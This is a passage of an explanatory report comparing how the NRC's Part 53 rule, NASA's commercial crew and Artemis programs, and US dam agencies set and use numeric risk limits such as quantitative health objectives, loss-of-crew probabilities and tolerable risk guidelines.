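The 1990 direction not to use the goals for "specific licensing decisions" was an obstacle. The staff replied that risk assessment had improved since then and that the NRC had increasingly compared plant risks with the QHOs. After Fukushima, for example, it did so when deciding whether to make plants move spent fuel out of storage pools sooner and whether boiling-water reactors needed filters on their containment vents. But the spent fuel decision concerned requirements for many plants, and the commissioners had always meant the goals for that use. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the staff also cited, is a better precedent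 because it applies to individual plants, but its numbers are guidelines.

### A limit that could only refuse

The NRC staff insisted that the quantitative health objectives (QHOs) would be one of several criteria and would not alone determine whether protection was adequate. The draft was therefore risk-informed under the NRC's 1999 definitions, but it would still have changed how the NRC used these numbers.

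Under the staff's draft, a reactor had to meet the numeric risk objective to get a license, but meeting it was not enough. A hypothetical reactor might have an estimated cancer risk to its neighbors of 0.5 in 1 million a year, a quarter of the objective, but depend heavily on a single barrier. The NRC could have refused it a license for weak defense in depth. A second hypothetical reactor might have several strong, independent barriers and an estimated risk of 2.2 in 1 million. It would have failed section 53.220, and no amount of defense in depth would have made up for the extra 0.2.

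Such a limit avoids the worst fault of risk-based regulation, which is that a low risk estimate can be used to justify a missing protection. It still shares another fault with risk-based regulation, because the outcome for the second reactor depends on a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Regulatory Guide 1.174 has "intentionally blurry" boundaries for that reason.

### The commissioners' votes

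Caputo deleted the paragraph. She wrote in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* that it "would have set risk-based limits" by "inappropriately codifying" numbers from the QHOs. Her first reason was consistency with the 1990 direction and the 1995 policy statement on risk assessment, which both reserve the safety goals for generic use.

Second, Caputo argued that risk-based regulation is inconsistent with the NRC's duty to consider costs, which applies except where a measure is necessary for adequate protection. Suppose the owner of the second reactor could lower its risk from 2.2 to 2.0 in 1 million only by spending $300 million (again an invented figure). A fixed limit would require the spending, however small the benefit.

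The same could be said of any fixed rule, including the requirement for a second emergency pump. Regulators normally weigh the cost of a rule when they adopt it, and after that it binds everyone. The argument is stronger against the staff's position. The staff denied that the QHOs alone defined adequate protection, but wanted a Framework A plant to meet them as part of demonstrating it. If the QHOs go further than adequate protection requires, as the NRC had long maintained, then someone has to justify the cost of going further.

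The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, was less settled on whether to codify the QHOs. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0021* quotes its November 2022 letter, in which the committee warned that the QHOs had limitations in capturing "the value and risk of nuclear technologies", that the uncertainties were large, and that codifying the QHOs could inhibit more innovative approaches. But at a June 2023 meeting, committee member David Petti described the case for codifying them. He said advanced reactors would meet the QHOs with ample margin, so the limits would not make the rule stricter. Without them, he said, "there's a hole", and the staff might feel compelled to fill it with extra requirements that would be harder to apply to every technology.

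Petti's point deserves more weight than it got. A limit gives designers a clear target and poses little threat to those whose reactors are far below it. The designers with the most to lose are those whose reactors are near the limit, and those who can't yet show how risky their reactor is because it has no operating history.

The four commissioners voted differently on the staff's draft but agreed about the QHOs. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) lists Chair Hanson as approving the draft and Commissioners Wright, Caputo and Crowell as approving it in part and disapproving it in part. Crowell, who voted last, wrote that he agreed with "all three of my colleagues" that making the QHOs the sole risk metric was not prudent at that time.

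Crowell had the most reservations. He saw little difference between a codified QHO and a policy that every applicant would meet anyway, and he would have been concerned about an applicant who couldn't meet it. He also agreed with the staff that Part 53 needed some high-level standard because it dropped the prescriptive rules. He accepted Hanson's alternative, in which applicants would define their own metric, but identified two drawbacks.

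One drawback is that the public loses an easier way to object. When the NRC puts a number in a rule, it must publish a proposal and consider comments. If an applicant submits the number in a technical report, the public's first official chance to object is to intervene in the license hearing, which is far more burdensome than sending a comment. The other drawback is that applicants face more challenges. Opponents can't normally challenge an NRC rule in a reactor licensing hearing, but they can challenge guidance, so they could dispute the metric in every case.

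Crowell wanted the NRC to hold public meetings, publish each proposed metric for comment, and gradually build a library of approved metrics in the regulations. He had also considered codifying the QHOs as an option for applicants who didn't want to invent their own metric, but he didn't press the idea. Codifying them seems the neatest solution, because it would have given cautious applicants a known target without binding the others, and the public could have commented on it through the ordinary process.

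### What the commissioners asked for instead

The NRC's secretary, Carrie Safford (2024), recorded the decision in a memorandum dated March 4. Applicants would have to propose at least one "comprehensive plant risk metric" and explain its method and key assumptions. The metric should approximate the plant's total risk, covering all hazards and modes of operation as far as practicable. Applicants could use simplified methods for some hazards if they had a good technical reason, but they could not simply leave out fire the way the owner in the pump example did at first.

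The commissioners attached three conditions to the metric. First, NRC approval of it would not by itself indicate adequate protection. Staff would consider the metric as part of a larger set of requirements, as they do for existing plants. Second, staff were to look for ways to stop an owner from changing an approved metric without permission. Third, the metric would inform the original license and later decisions, such as license amendments and some backfits. It would not be a "speed limit", as Crowell put it in agreeing with Hanson, or a "real-time requirement" that the owner must continuously demonstrate.

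The third condition matters when knowledge changes. Suppose the NRC licenses a reactor with an estimated cancer risk of 1.5 in 1 million against an agreed objective of 2 in 1 million. Ten years later, geologists find that strong earthquakes are more common at the site than they thought, and the estimate rises to 2.5 in 1 million. If the objective were a continuous limit, the plant would be in violation even though nothing about it had changed. Under the 2024 direction, the NRC would use the new estimate to help decide whether to require improvements. That avoids sudden shutdowns over revised calculations, but nobody knows in advance how far above the objective an estimate must rise before the NRC acts. The commissioners knew this was unresolved and told staff to run tabletop exercises on, among other things, the "likelihood and regulatory consequences" of exceeding a metric during operation.

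The same decision removed a proposed requirement that would have helped catch such changes. Under the staff's proposed facility safety program, each owner would have periodically looked for new hazard information and considered affordable ways to reduce risk. Caputo objected that existing plants have no such duty and that the staff's own analysis showed only costs for owners. Crowell feared that dropping the program would send the wrong signal. The commissioners told staff to explain how the NRC itself would keep watching for new hazards, as it does for existing plants.

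### What the final rule requires

In the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations, the final text of section 53.220, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires the risk analysis to include comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy "associated risk performance objectives". These objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety". The section separately requires defense in depth.

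| March 2024 direction | Section 53.220 in the final rule |
|---|---|
| Keep the QHOs out | Contains no numbers |
| Applicants propose the metric | Requires metrics and objectives acceptable to the NRC, but does not specify who proposes them |
| Approval does not by itself show adequate protection | Does not mention adequate protection |
| No continuous demonstration | Does not mention continuous demonstration |

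The silence on adequate protection is unsurprising, because the commissioners had asked staff to explain that point in the preamble. But they had also wanted "clear direction in Part 53" that the metric was not a real-time requirement, and section 53.220 doesn't give any. Section 53.450 requires owners to maintain the risk analysis and update it as the plant changes (eCFR). Owners therefore have to keep the estimate current, which is different from proving every day that it is below a limit.

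The NRC kept the number out of the rule but still requires applicants to meet an objective. An applicant whose analysis doesn't satisfy an acceptable one hasn't complied with section 53.220. The commissioners changed who chooses the objective and when. The staff would have set one figure for every applicant beforehand, while the final rule lets the NRC accept an objective case by case or through guidance.

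The final rule also lets applicants calculate risk using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), other systematic evaluations or a combination. Caputo had objected to making PRA compulsory, and the commissioners had told staff not to treat industry PRA standards as a strict checklist. A simple reactor may not need an elaborate PRA, but applicants who use different metrics and methods will produce numbers that are hard to compare.

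The final rule also dropped some deterministic requirements. NRC's *Part 53*, the agency's own summary of the rule, lists the single failure criterion among them. Under that criterion, designers assume that a component fails and show that the plant can still perform its safety functions. The NRC objects that this test does not consider how much the component matters to risk. It argues that risk evaluations, defense in depth and performance monitoring together ensure that a plant meets its objectives. That may well be right for a well-understood plant. But the staff had wanted the QHOs because Part 53 would have fewer fixed rules, and the final version omits the QHOs as well as those requirements.

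### Freedom for designers and doubt about "safe enough"

The best argument for leaving out the numbers is that it lets designers choose a measure that tracks how radioactive material would escape from their particular reactor. White, writing about the proposed rule, called its requirement for a comprehensive metric a departure from earlier practice, but thought it could complete a framework that works for any technology.

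Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that NRC officials also expect Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application. These forecasts cover the whole rule, including fewer exemptions. Negotiating metrics case by case could make reviews slower and more expensive, at least for the first few applicants.

The Breakthrough Institute, which advocates for nuclear power, has criticized both versions. Its *Five Questions for NRC Chair Chris Hanson* objected, much as Stein did, that harms at the level of the QHOs are too small to measure, and added that the NRC therefore could not enforce them. The institute also raised this objection to the proposed replacement, under which the applicant would choose the number. The objection applies to any comprehensive risk metric set at a similar level, whoever chooses it.

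After the final rule appeared, Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticized the rule for having no clear definition of "safe enough". The QHOs are absent from the requirements, but the NRC still refers to them in the final rule, and it introduced the new metrics without a clear baseline. The institute concluded that the rule gives applicants flexibility but leaves them with uncertainty. Although it had opposed the QHOs as a standard, the institute also considered the lack of a clear standard a problem.

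In August 2026 the NRC began to supply the missing detail with a draft regulatory guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which describes approaches that staff would accept. The agency has asked for public comments, which partly answers Crowell's complaint because people can now respond to the general approaches before an applicant uses them. The guide will probably become the standard in practice, because applicants who follow it avoid an argument. But applicants may still propose something else, and opponents may still challenge the number in a hearing.

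### Why dose limits bind

The commissioners did not object to binding numbers as such. Caputo deleted the QHOs but rewrote the draft's sections on radiation dose to require plants to meet the existing standards in Part 20 of the regulations. Crowell noted with approval that all his colleagues also kept those standards. The final rule also amended Part 20 to cover the new plants, and NRC (2026) corrected minor wording errors two weeks later.

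The main limit for the public is 0.1 rem a year from a plant's normal operation. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body.) The Environmental Protection Agency has a stricter standard of 0.025 rem a year to the whole body for power plants and other uranium fuel facilities. Owners must also keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, which depends on cost and technology, so even these rules combine numeric limits with judgment. The commissioners removed the staff's proposal to apply this duty to plant design, but kept design objectives for radioactive releases.

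A dose limit is easier to enforce than a limit on accident frequency because the dose comes from releases that have happened. The owner measures what leaves the plant in air and water and calculates how much radiation a person nearby would receive. The calculation involves assumptions, such as where people live and what they eat, but inspectors can check the releases every year and take samples outside the fence. These checks can reveal a dose that is three times what the owner predicted.

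An accident frequency offers no such check. Suppose the law limited CDF to 1 in 10,000 a year and a reactor's true frequency were ten times that. The reactor would still have about a 96 percent chance of running for 40 years without core damage, compared with 99.6 percent for a reactor exactly at the limit. The regulator could hardly tell the two apart from 40 years of operation without core damage, so it would have to use a model's estimate to judge compliance.

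Design-basis accidents fall somewhere between these cases. The designer has to model the consequences but, as with other deterministic requirements, doesn't have to estimate how often the accident occurs. The commissioners made a similar distinction in 1999, when they exempted dose-limit calculations from their objection to risk-based regulation.

### Executive Order 14300 and the agency's judgment

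A regulator that keeps numeric risk limits out of its rules has to rely more on the people who interpret those rules. On May 23, 2025, while the NRC was still finishing Part 53, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The order also told the NRC to reorganize, reduce its staff, and cut the advisory committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires, though it allowed teams that license new reactors to grow.

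Under Part 53, the NRC has to decide whether an unfamiliar metric captures the main dangers of an unfamiliar reactor, and whether the proposed objective is strict enough. More licensing staff would help with those decisions, but reducing the advisory committee's role would not, since the committee had warned about the weaknesses of the quantitative health objectives and one of its members had pointed out the gap that removing them would leave.

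The order favored more numbers, telling the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal would add new definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to the regulations, but it leaves the thresholds that separate them to a draft guide, DG-1454. Part 53 likewise includes risk objectives in the rule but leaves their numbers to guidance.

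Other parts of the proposal would give calculated risks a larger role. Owners can now make certain changes to a plant without NRC approval if the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment failures. The NRC wants to let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change meets this test. Those results would then help determine whether the agency reviews a change at all, which would give them more influence than they have when staff weigh them during a review. Owners could also adopt some new calculation methods without review if they had an acceptable program for checking them.

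The proposal would also let owners and applicants replace prescriptive requirements with risk-informed alternatives, and depart from the NRC's general design criteria without asking for an exemption. These options are voluntary, so critics could repeat their old complaint that owners use risk results mainly to relax the rules.

The NRC defends the package as the result of decades of experience, advice from nuclear experts and vetting by its own specialists. It acknowledges that some of the changes "had not been advanced as regulatory priorities" before the order. In its draft analysis, the agency estimates that it and the industry would save $1.86 billion, or about $800 million when future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year. The proposal is not final, and the agency could still change the thresholds or how much they count.

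## How NASA uses loss-of-crew numbers

NASA put an accident probability in its 2014 contracts with Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, whereas the NRC's commissioners would not put one in Part 53. The loss-of-crew probability, which is the estimated chance that a mission kills or permanently disables at least one crew member, could be no more than 1 in 270. A company that met this limit still could not fly until NASA officials accepted the remaining risk. If a company missed it, NASA's program office could request a waiver.

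NASA buys the flight and sends its own employees, who know the danger and agree to it, whereas the neighbors of a reactor regulated by the NRC have mostly not been asked to accept the risk. This difference helps explain why NASA's figure of 1 in 270 per mission is more than 7,000 times the NRC's objective for a neighbor's yearly risk of prompt death.

### From objectives to a recorded choice

In December 2008 NASA approved a directive that split risk management into two processes. *Achieving a Risk-informed Decision-making Environment at NASA* (Dezfuli, 2010) describes them as risk-informed decision-making, which helps managers choose a direction, and continuous risk management, which deals with the risks of carrying it out. The 2022 edition, NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements*, defines risk as the potential to fall short of stated objectives and breaks it down into scenarios,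 likelihoods and consequences, as Kaplan and Garrick did.

Suppose NASA wants to reduce the danger that orbital debris poses to a docked capsule. Managers first state their objectives, such as safety, cost and schedule, and choose a performance measure for each, such as loss-of-crew probability, dollars and months of delay. They then list alternatives, such as installing a thicker shield, or keeping the old shield and inspecting the capsule with the station's cameras before the crew goes home.

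Analysts estimate how each alternative would perform on every measure and how uncertain the estimates are. Suppose the mean loss-of-crew probability is 1 in 280 with the thicker shield and 1 in 300 with inspections. Inspections look slightly safer, but their estimate is less certain because nobody is sure how small a hole the cameras could detect. The analysts are 90 percent confident that the risk is no worse than 1 in 250 with the shield and 1 in 150 with inspections.

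Under NASA's (2010) handbook for this process, managers set a risk tolerance for each performance measure and then work out "risk-normalized" commitments. A manager who tolerates a 10 percent chance of missing the safety commitment could promise 1 in 250 with the shield but only 1 in 150 with inspections. The shield is better by this method, although inspections would look better if managers compared mean values, as the NRC does.

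The managers and other interested parties then deliberate, partly to consider what the analysis leaves out. NASA's example is a performance history that the risk models don't capture. In the capsule case, somebody might point out that finding a hole helps only if the crew has another way home.

Finally, the manager chooses an option and records the reasons, along with the other options, the risk results for each, and the pros and cons. To accept a safety risk, the manager must also find that NASA has done everything practical to reduce it, and one named person, never a committee, is accountable for the decision. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health each state whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. If one of them disagrees, the decision goes up a level. The astronauts' official spokesperson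 and their managers must also consent. Under rules like these, the NRC would have had to record its reasons at Davis-Besse, and GAO could have reviewed them.

These checks depend on the technical authorities being independent. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) found that the official serving as the program's safety authority also managed safety for the program, within its budget and schedule. He would therefore have endorsed certification in both roles. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia had criticized similar arrangements. NASA agreed to separate the two jobs.

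### Rules that apply whatever the estimate

NASA also has fixed requirements for any spacecraft that carries people. A crew must be able to abort a launch and get out of the spacecraft in an emergency, and the lunar landers must allow manual control. A spacecraft must tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe. Boeing and SpaceX had to submit an assessment of fault tolerance and an analysis of human error, whatever their loss-of-crew estimates were.

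SpaceX's planned lunar lander shows why the failure rule is useful. The crew compartment is more than 115 feet above the ground, and an elevator is the only way back up. If analysts put the chance of a fatal jam at 1 in 1,000 (an illustrative figure), that would be only 4 percent of the 1 in 40 risk that NASA allows for lunar operations. A manager looking at the total might not worry about it. The failure rule makes engineers ask what the crew would do if the elevator jammed.

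Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that SpaceX is concentrating on redundant mechanisms within the elevator. NASA lists the elevator as a top risk and is working with the company on another way into the lander. A separate way in seems safer, because a bent rail could stop the elevator even if it had two motors.

NASA can waive these requirements, but if a waiver affects safety, NASA requires the same signatures and written reasons as for any other decision to accept risk. It treats a cut in promised flight tests the same way.

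### How the companies had to show 1 in 270

Each company's figure came from a probabilistic safety analysis, which models the scenarios that could kill or disable the crew, much as a reactor PRA models core damage. According to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*, the limit of 1 in 270 covered a 210-day flight, and launch and reentry had a separate limit of 1 in 500. If launch and reentry used their full limit, a risk of about 1 in 590 would be left for the months in between, which the capsule spends mostly parked at the station.

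Debris was the largest contributor to the estimated risk during development. NASA updated its debris model in 2014, after it had set the loss-of-crew limit. The new model covered more of the orbital environment and a wider range of debris sizes, and it accounted for the density of the material. The update made the limit harder to meet even though the capsules had not changed. Both companies responded by adding shielding.

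GAO found that different NASA offices planned to judge the same capsules in four different ways:

| Who would judge | Limit | Debris model | Counts inspections in orbit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes |
| Program office | 1 in 270 | Old | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | No |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No |

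Both companies could therefore fail the program office's test and pass the agency's. Boeing could also pass the program office's 1 in 270 test with the old debris model and fail the agency's 1 in 150 test with the new one, so a limit means little unless the inputs to the calculation are specified.

The consequences of missing a limit differed too. A company that missed 1 in 270 would need a waiver, which the program would request as part of certification. The 1 in 150 limit came from a 2011 safety memo. Under that memo, a breach would trigger a review of whether to terminate the whole program, so officials would still have had a choice.

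The program manager told GAO that the metric worked best as a design tool. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA, warned in 2018 against treating it as an absolute measure of the risk in operation. The extra shielding supports both views, because the companies could see that debris dominated the estimate and add protection against it, whether or not 1 in 270 was the right total.

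The program had worried since 2015 that neither company would meet the requirement. GAO asked NASA to settle how it would determine its tolerance for this risk, but NASA only partly agreed and pointed to its existing documents. GAO later recorded that NASA had documented Boeing's compliance in August 2019 and SpaceX's in March 2020, so on paper there was no longer a shortfall to waive. But if the contract terms stayed as the contracting officer had described them, Boeing met a less demanding requirement than SpaceX did.

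NASA also wanted evidence that did not come from the risk model. The companies had to identify hazards, explain how they would control each one, and show by inspection or test that the controls worked. By March 2018, NASA had approved only 2 of Boeing's 89 safety-specific submissions and none of SpaceX's 89. Each company also had to fly once without a crew and once with one before certification. Officials told GAO that testing can uncover unknown problems, which a risk model misses.

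SpaceX flew its first crewed test in May 2020. According to SpaceNews, Steve Jurczyk, then NASA's associate administrator, said that much of a flight readiness review consists of "reviewing and accepting the risks". Bob Behnken, one of the two astronauts, said that when they heard loss-of-crew numbers, they examined the risks in more detail than the overall statistics provide.

### Twelve missions, and the Shuttle's 135

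NASA ordered six regular missions from each company. If all twelve had a loss-of-crew probability of exactly 1 in 270, and the missions were independent, the chance of losing at least one crew would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{269}{270}\right)^{12} \approx 0.044,$$

or about 4.4 percent. At 1 in 150 it would be 7.7 percent. This is illustrative arithmetic, and a design flaw shared by several flights would break the assumption of independence.

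Twelve safe flights would also be weak evidence that the estimate was right. If the chance of losing the crew were 1 in 90 on each flight, the figure SpaceNews gives for the Shuttle when it retired in 2011, all twelve flights would still end safely 87 percent of the time.

The Shuttle flew 135 times, which is enough for a better test of risk estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

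NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights, or about 1 in 70. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39 percent if the engineers' had been. The flight record is therefore consistent with the engineers' estimate but not with the managers'.

NASA later used PRA to reconstruct how the risk had changed over the program, and estimated a risk of roughly 1 in 10 for the first flight, in 1981. The improvement to 1 in 90 reflects real repairs, many of which followed the two accidents. The early estimate is uncertain, though still far closer to the truth than 1 in 100,000. If a risk of 1 in 10 had applied to all 24 flights before Challenger, the chance of all of them returning safely would have been only about 8 percent, so either the risk fell quickly, NASA was lucky, or the reconstruction is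 somewhat pessimistic.

The analysts could make the reconstruction because they knew, in hindsight, about failures that nobody had taken seriously enough in 1981. A new capsule has no such history, so an estimate of 1 in 270 for its first flights is probably best read as the risk from hazards that engineers already know about.

### Bringing Starliner home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. Engineers spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and in orbit. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams home safely, but some NASA engineers were not convinced. On August 24 NASA decided to return Starliner without them. It landed safely in September, and the two astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule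 the following March.

NASA had documented five years earlier that Starliner met its loss-of-crew requirement, but that was little help once the thrusters behaved in ways the engineers could not fully explain. NASA's leaders based the decision on the uncertainty about the thrusters and the lack of agreement among their experts. They also had another good way to bring the crew home. Without it, the same doubts might reasonably have led to a different choice.

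The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious. Even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 20 (an illustrative figure), the capsule would have landed safely 19 times out of 20.

NASA handled the return better than what came before it. In an investigation completed in November 2025, NASA found that hardware failures, gaps in qualification (the testing that shows hardware can withstand flight conditions), leaders' mistakes and a breakdown in culture had together created risks inconsistent with its standards for human spaceflight. So a capsule could meet the contract's loss-of-crew number even though its hardware had not had all the testing it needed.

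The advisory panel's 2025 report, which SpaceQ quotes, also criticized NASA for never declaring a mishap or a high-visibility close call, although Starliner had lost control in at least one axis near the station. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel thought fixed-price contracts for vehicles still in development had led to misaligned expectations. NASA's engineers don't make the design decisions under such contracts, so they have to judge risks in hardware they know less well.

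### A higher limit for the Moon

NASA's loss-of-crew thresholds for the first two landings of Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon, are 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. The difference leaves about 1 in 120 for launch, the journey and the return to Earth. Spaceflight Now compares these thresholds with odds of 1 in 10 for Apollo crews. Two landings at 1 in 30 each would carry a 6.6 percent chance of at least one loss, which is higher than the chance across twelve space station missions at 1 in 270 each.

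NASA's inspector general reviewed the landers in March 2026 and focused on issues that meeting the thresholds would not resolve. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. The review also found gaps in the analysis of how a crew might survive a catastrophic event that did not kill them immediately. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* also reports that NASA cannot currently rescue a crew stranded in space or on the Moon. NASA is going ahead without a rescue ship, which would provide defense in depth.

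The advisory panel's main complaint was that NASA planned to attempt too many things for the first time on one mission. Artemis III was to be the first crewed landing, and it depended on refueling a lander in orbit on a scale that nobody had attempted. The panel had raised the problem in its 2023 report, and at a December 2025 meeting it recommended that NASA reexamine the mission's objectives and possibly its architecture, as ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans* reports. One option was to spread the firsts over several flights. The case for doing so is stronger if nobody trusts the loss-of-crew estimate, because each earlier flight replaces some assumptions with experience.

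SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* appeared on February 26, 2026. The next day, NASA announced a new plan along similar lines. Artemis III will test docking with one or both landers in Earth orbit in 2027. NASA hopes to attempt two crewed landings in 2028, after uncrewed test landings.

Those test landings are a weak check on the thresholds. A lander with a 1 in 10 chance of failure would pass a single test 90 percent of the time, and one that just met the 1 in 40 threshold would pass 97.5 percent of the time. Test landings are much better at exposing unexpected faults, but only if the lander flies the way it will with people aboard. The inspector general found that NASA was not following this principle, known as "test like you fly", for the uncrewed demonstrations. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*,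 NASA was also not ensuring that SpaceX's lander would meet the requirement for manual control, and the February changes to the plan did not affect either finding.

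## How US dam agencies use tolerable risk guidelines

Two federal agencies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, own many of the large dams in the US. Reclamation is responsible for 360 storage dams and dikes in the West whose failure could do serious harm, and the Corps owns dams across the country. These dams already hold back water above places where people live, so the agencies can't avoid the risk as NASA could by sending a capsule it doubted home without a crew. Both agencies estimate how likely each dam is to fail and how many people would die if it did. They compare the results with tolerable risk guidelines, which are non-binding levels of risk above which the case for reducing the risk grows stronger.

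Until the 1970s, engineers checked dams against fixed standards and judged each one either "safe" or "unsafe" (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020, *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies*). A dam whose failure might kill one person typically had to meet the same standard as one that could kill thousands.

According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the agency's dam safety program grew out of the 1976 failure of its Teton Dam. To reduce grouting, designers had dug trenches through broken rock in the foundation and filled them with compacted soil, which put erodible material directly against open cracks. The trenches resembled a design that Reclamation knew well, so engineers did not immediately see the danger. Today a team would have to ask how such a design change could make the dam fail.

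### From a failure story to a yearly number

A team first lists potential failure modes, the ways the dam could go from normal operation to an uncontrolled release of the reservoir. In one of Reclamation's examples, water seeping through fractured rock carries soil away from the base of the dam. The gaps join up, attempts to stop the leak fail, and the crest collapses. The team splits each failure mode into a sequence of events and multiplies their probabilities, as nuclear analysts do with event trees.

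Take an invented dam that stands on loose sand. A strong earthquake strikes once in 2,000 years on average. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that the sand behaves like a liquid, then a 20 percent chance that the crest sinks below the water, and then a 50 percent chance that the overflow cuts through the dam. The yearly probability of this failure is

$$\frac{1}{2000} \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1 \times 10^{-5},$$

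or 1 in 100,000. The annual failure probability of the whole dam is the chance that any of its failure modes occurs in a given year. Teams usually just add up the separate probabilities, which slightly overcounts.

Specialists estimate the frequency of floods and earthquakes with published methods. The other probabilities come mostly from judgment. Engineers list the reasons an event is more or less likely at the dam, then start from 50 percent, or from a frequency seen at other dams, and adjust that figure up or down. A facilitator challenges unreasonable estimates and can stop the analysis if the team keeps misreading the evidence. Nuclear analysts depend on judgment too, but they have failure records for thousands of similar pumps and valves, whereas dams are harder to compare because each has its own foundation.

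Reclamation argues that it matters little in practice if the numbers are "off" by a factor of two or three. That is reasonable for the final result, but errors in the individual steps multiply. If the team mistakenly doubled each of the three judged probabilities in the earthquake example, the result would be eight times too high. France and colleagues recommended that the agencies replace judgment with historical data where possible. They also wanted better treatment of human error and of failures that depend on one another.

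To estimate deaths, Reclamation mainly considers how severe the flood would be and how much warning people would get. Its fatality rates come from about 60 past floods and dam failures over a century, none of which rapidly flooded a very large city. Analysts then calculate the annualized life loss, which is the average number of deaths per year to expect from dam failure:

$$\text{Annualized life loss} = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

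Here $p_i$ is the yearly probability of failure mode $i$, and $L_i$ is the number of people it would kill.

### Reading the chart

Reclamation plots its estimates on a chart with the yearly probability of failure on the vertical axis and the number of deaths on the horizontal axis. Both scales rise in multiples of ten. Diagonal lines connect points with the same annualized life loss, so a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills 1 person is on the same line as a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 100.

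Reclamation's guideline is a single line across this chart, with three parts:

| Deaths if the dam fails | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 10 to 1,000 | Annualized life loss of 0.001 |
| Above 1,000 | Failure probability of 1 in a million a year |

Reclamation justifies the first part by comparing it with the average American's yearly chance of dying from any cause, which is about 0.9 percent, or 90 times higher. That average includes the elderly, which makes the dam's risk look smaller by comparison. A child's yearly risk of death is far lower, so the same dam would increase it by a much larger proportion. However, a dam failure would not kill everyone who lives downstream.

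The middle part sets a stricter standard for dams whose failure could kill many people. The last part limits how strict that standard can get, so that dams with a tiny chance of failure don't compete for money with much weaker ones. As a result, a dam that could kill 10,000 people meets the guideline at an annualized life loss of 0.01, ten times the middle figure. Reclamation therefore expects its teams to look harder for practical improvements at such dams. France and colleagues suggested that the agencies review these cutoffs.

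The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Safety of Dams* (2014) has the same guideline of 1 in 10,000 a year for failure probability. Its guideline for the risk of death to the person most at risk is also 1 in 10,000 a year, taking into account how often that person is in the flood's path and how likely the flood is to kill them. This individual guideline is 200 times the NRC's objective for prompt death near a reactor. For society as a whole, the Corps sets the limit as a sloping line on a chart. Reclamation reports that the federal agencies use the same basic thresholds. The Corps counts only the deaths that a dam failure would add to those the flood would have caused anyway. The 2014 regulation still appears to be in use, since the Corps plans to add to it the interim guidance on risk-informed design that it revised in August 2025.

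The Corps' societal chart looks like Reclamation's, but its vertical axis gives the probability of at least a given number of deaths, so the curve combines all the ways the dam could fail. France and colleagues warned that decision-makers who confuse the two charts could make mistakes.

### What the lines leave open

Reclamation does not let its staff justify a decision solely because a dam's estimated risk is above or below the guideline. It considers estimates slightly above the line often indistinguishable from those slightly below, and calls the guidelines, taken out of context, "merely lines on a drawing". It also makes no claim about how much risk society should accept. The Corps likewise states that its guidelines "should not be used alone" to decide how safe is safe enough. But its wording is stricter. It calls risks above the limits unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances,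 and requires staff to reduce societal risk to the limit regardless of cost.

Reclamation's technical team must write a "dam safety case", an argument that reconciles the risk estimate with the dam's design, construction and current condition. The team also considers whether new information could move the estimate across the guideline. It must make a definite recommendation rather than present a balanced summary, and managers then decide whether to accept it. This gives managers a clear proposal, but they may see less of the opposing case than managers at NASA, whose rules require a record of the alternatives with their pros and cons.

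A dam whose risk is below the limit may still need work. The agencies want risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety regulation under which risk is reduced until further reductions are impractical or their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Corps considers how far the risk is below the limit, how cost-effective a measure is, what good practice requires and what concerns the community has. Reclamation considers further reductions after the main safety case is finished. It would not rebuild a spillway to cut the failure probability from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million, but it might add a cheap protection that makes no measurable difference to the estimate.

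France and colleagues saw no evidence that the agencies applied this principle consistently and in detail. This is a serious gap, because without the principle a team can easily treat the guideline as the target and stop work as soon as a dam's risk falls below it.

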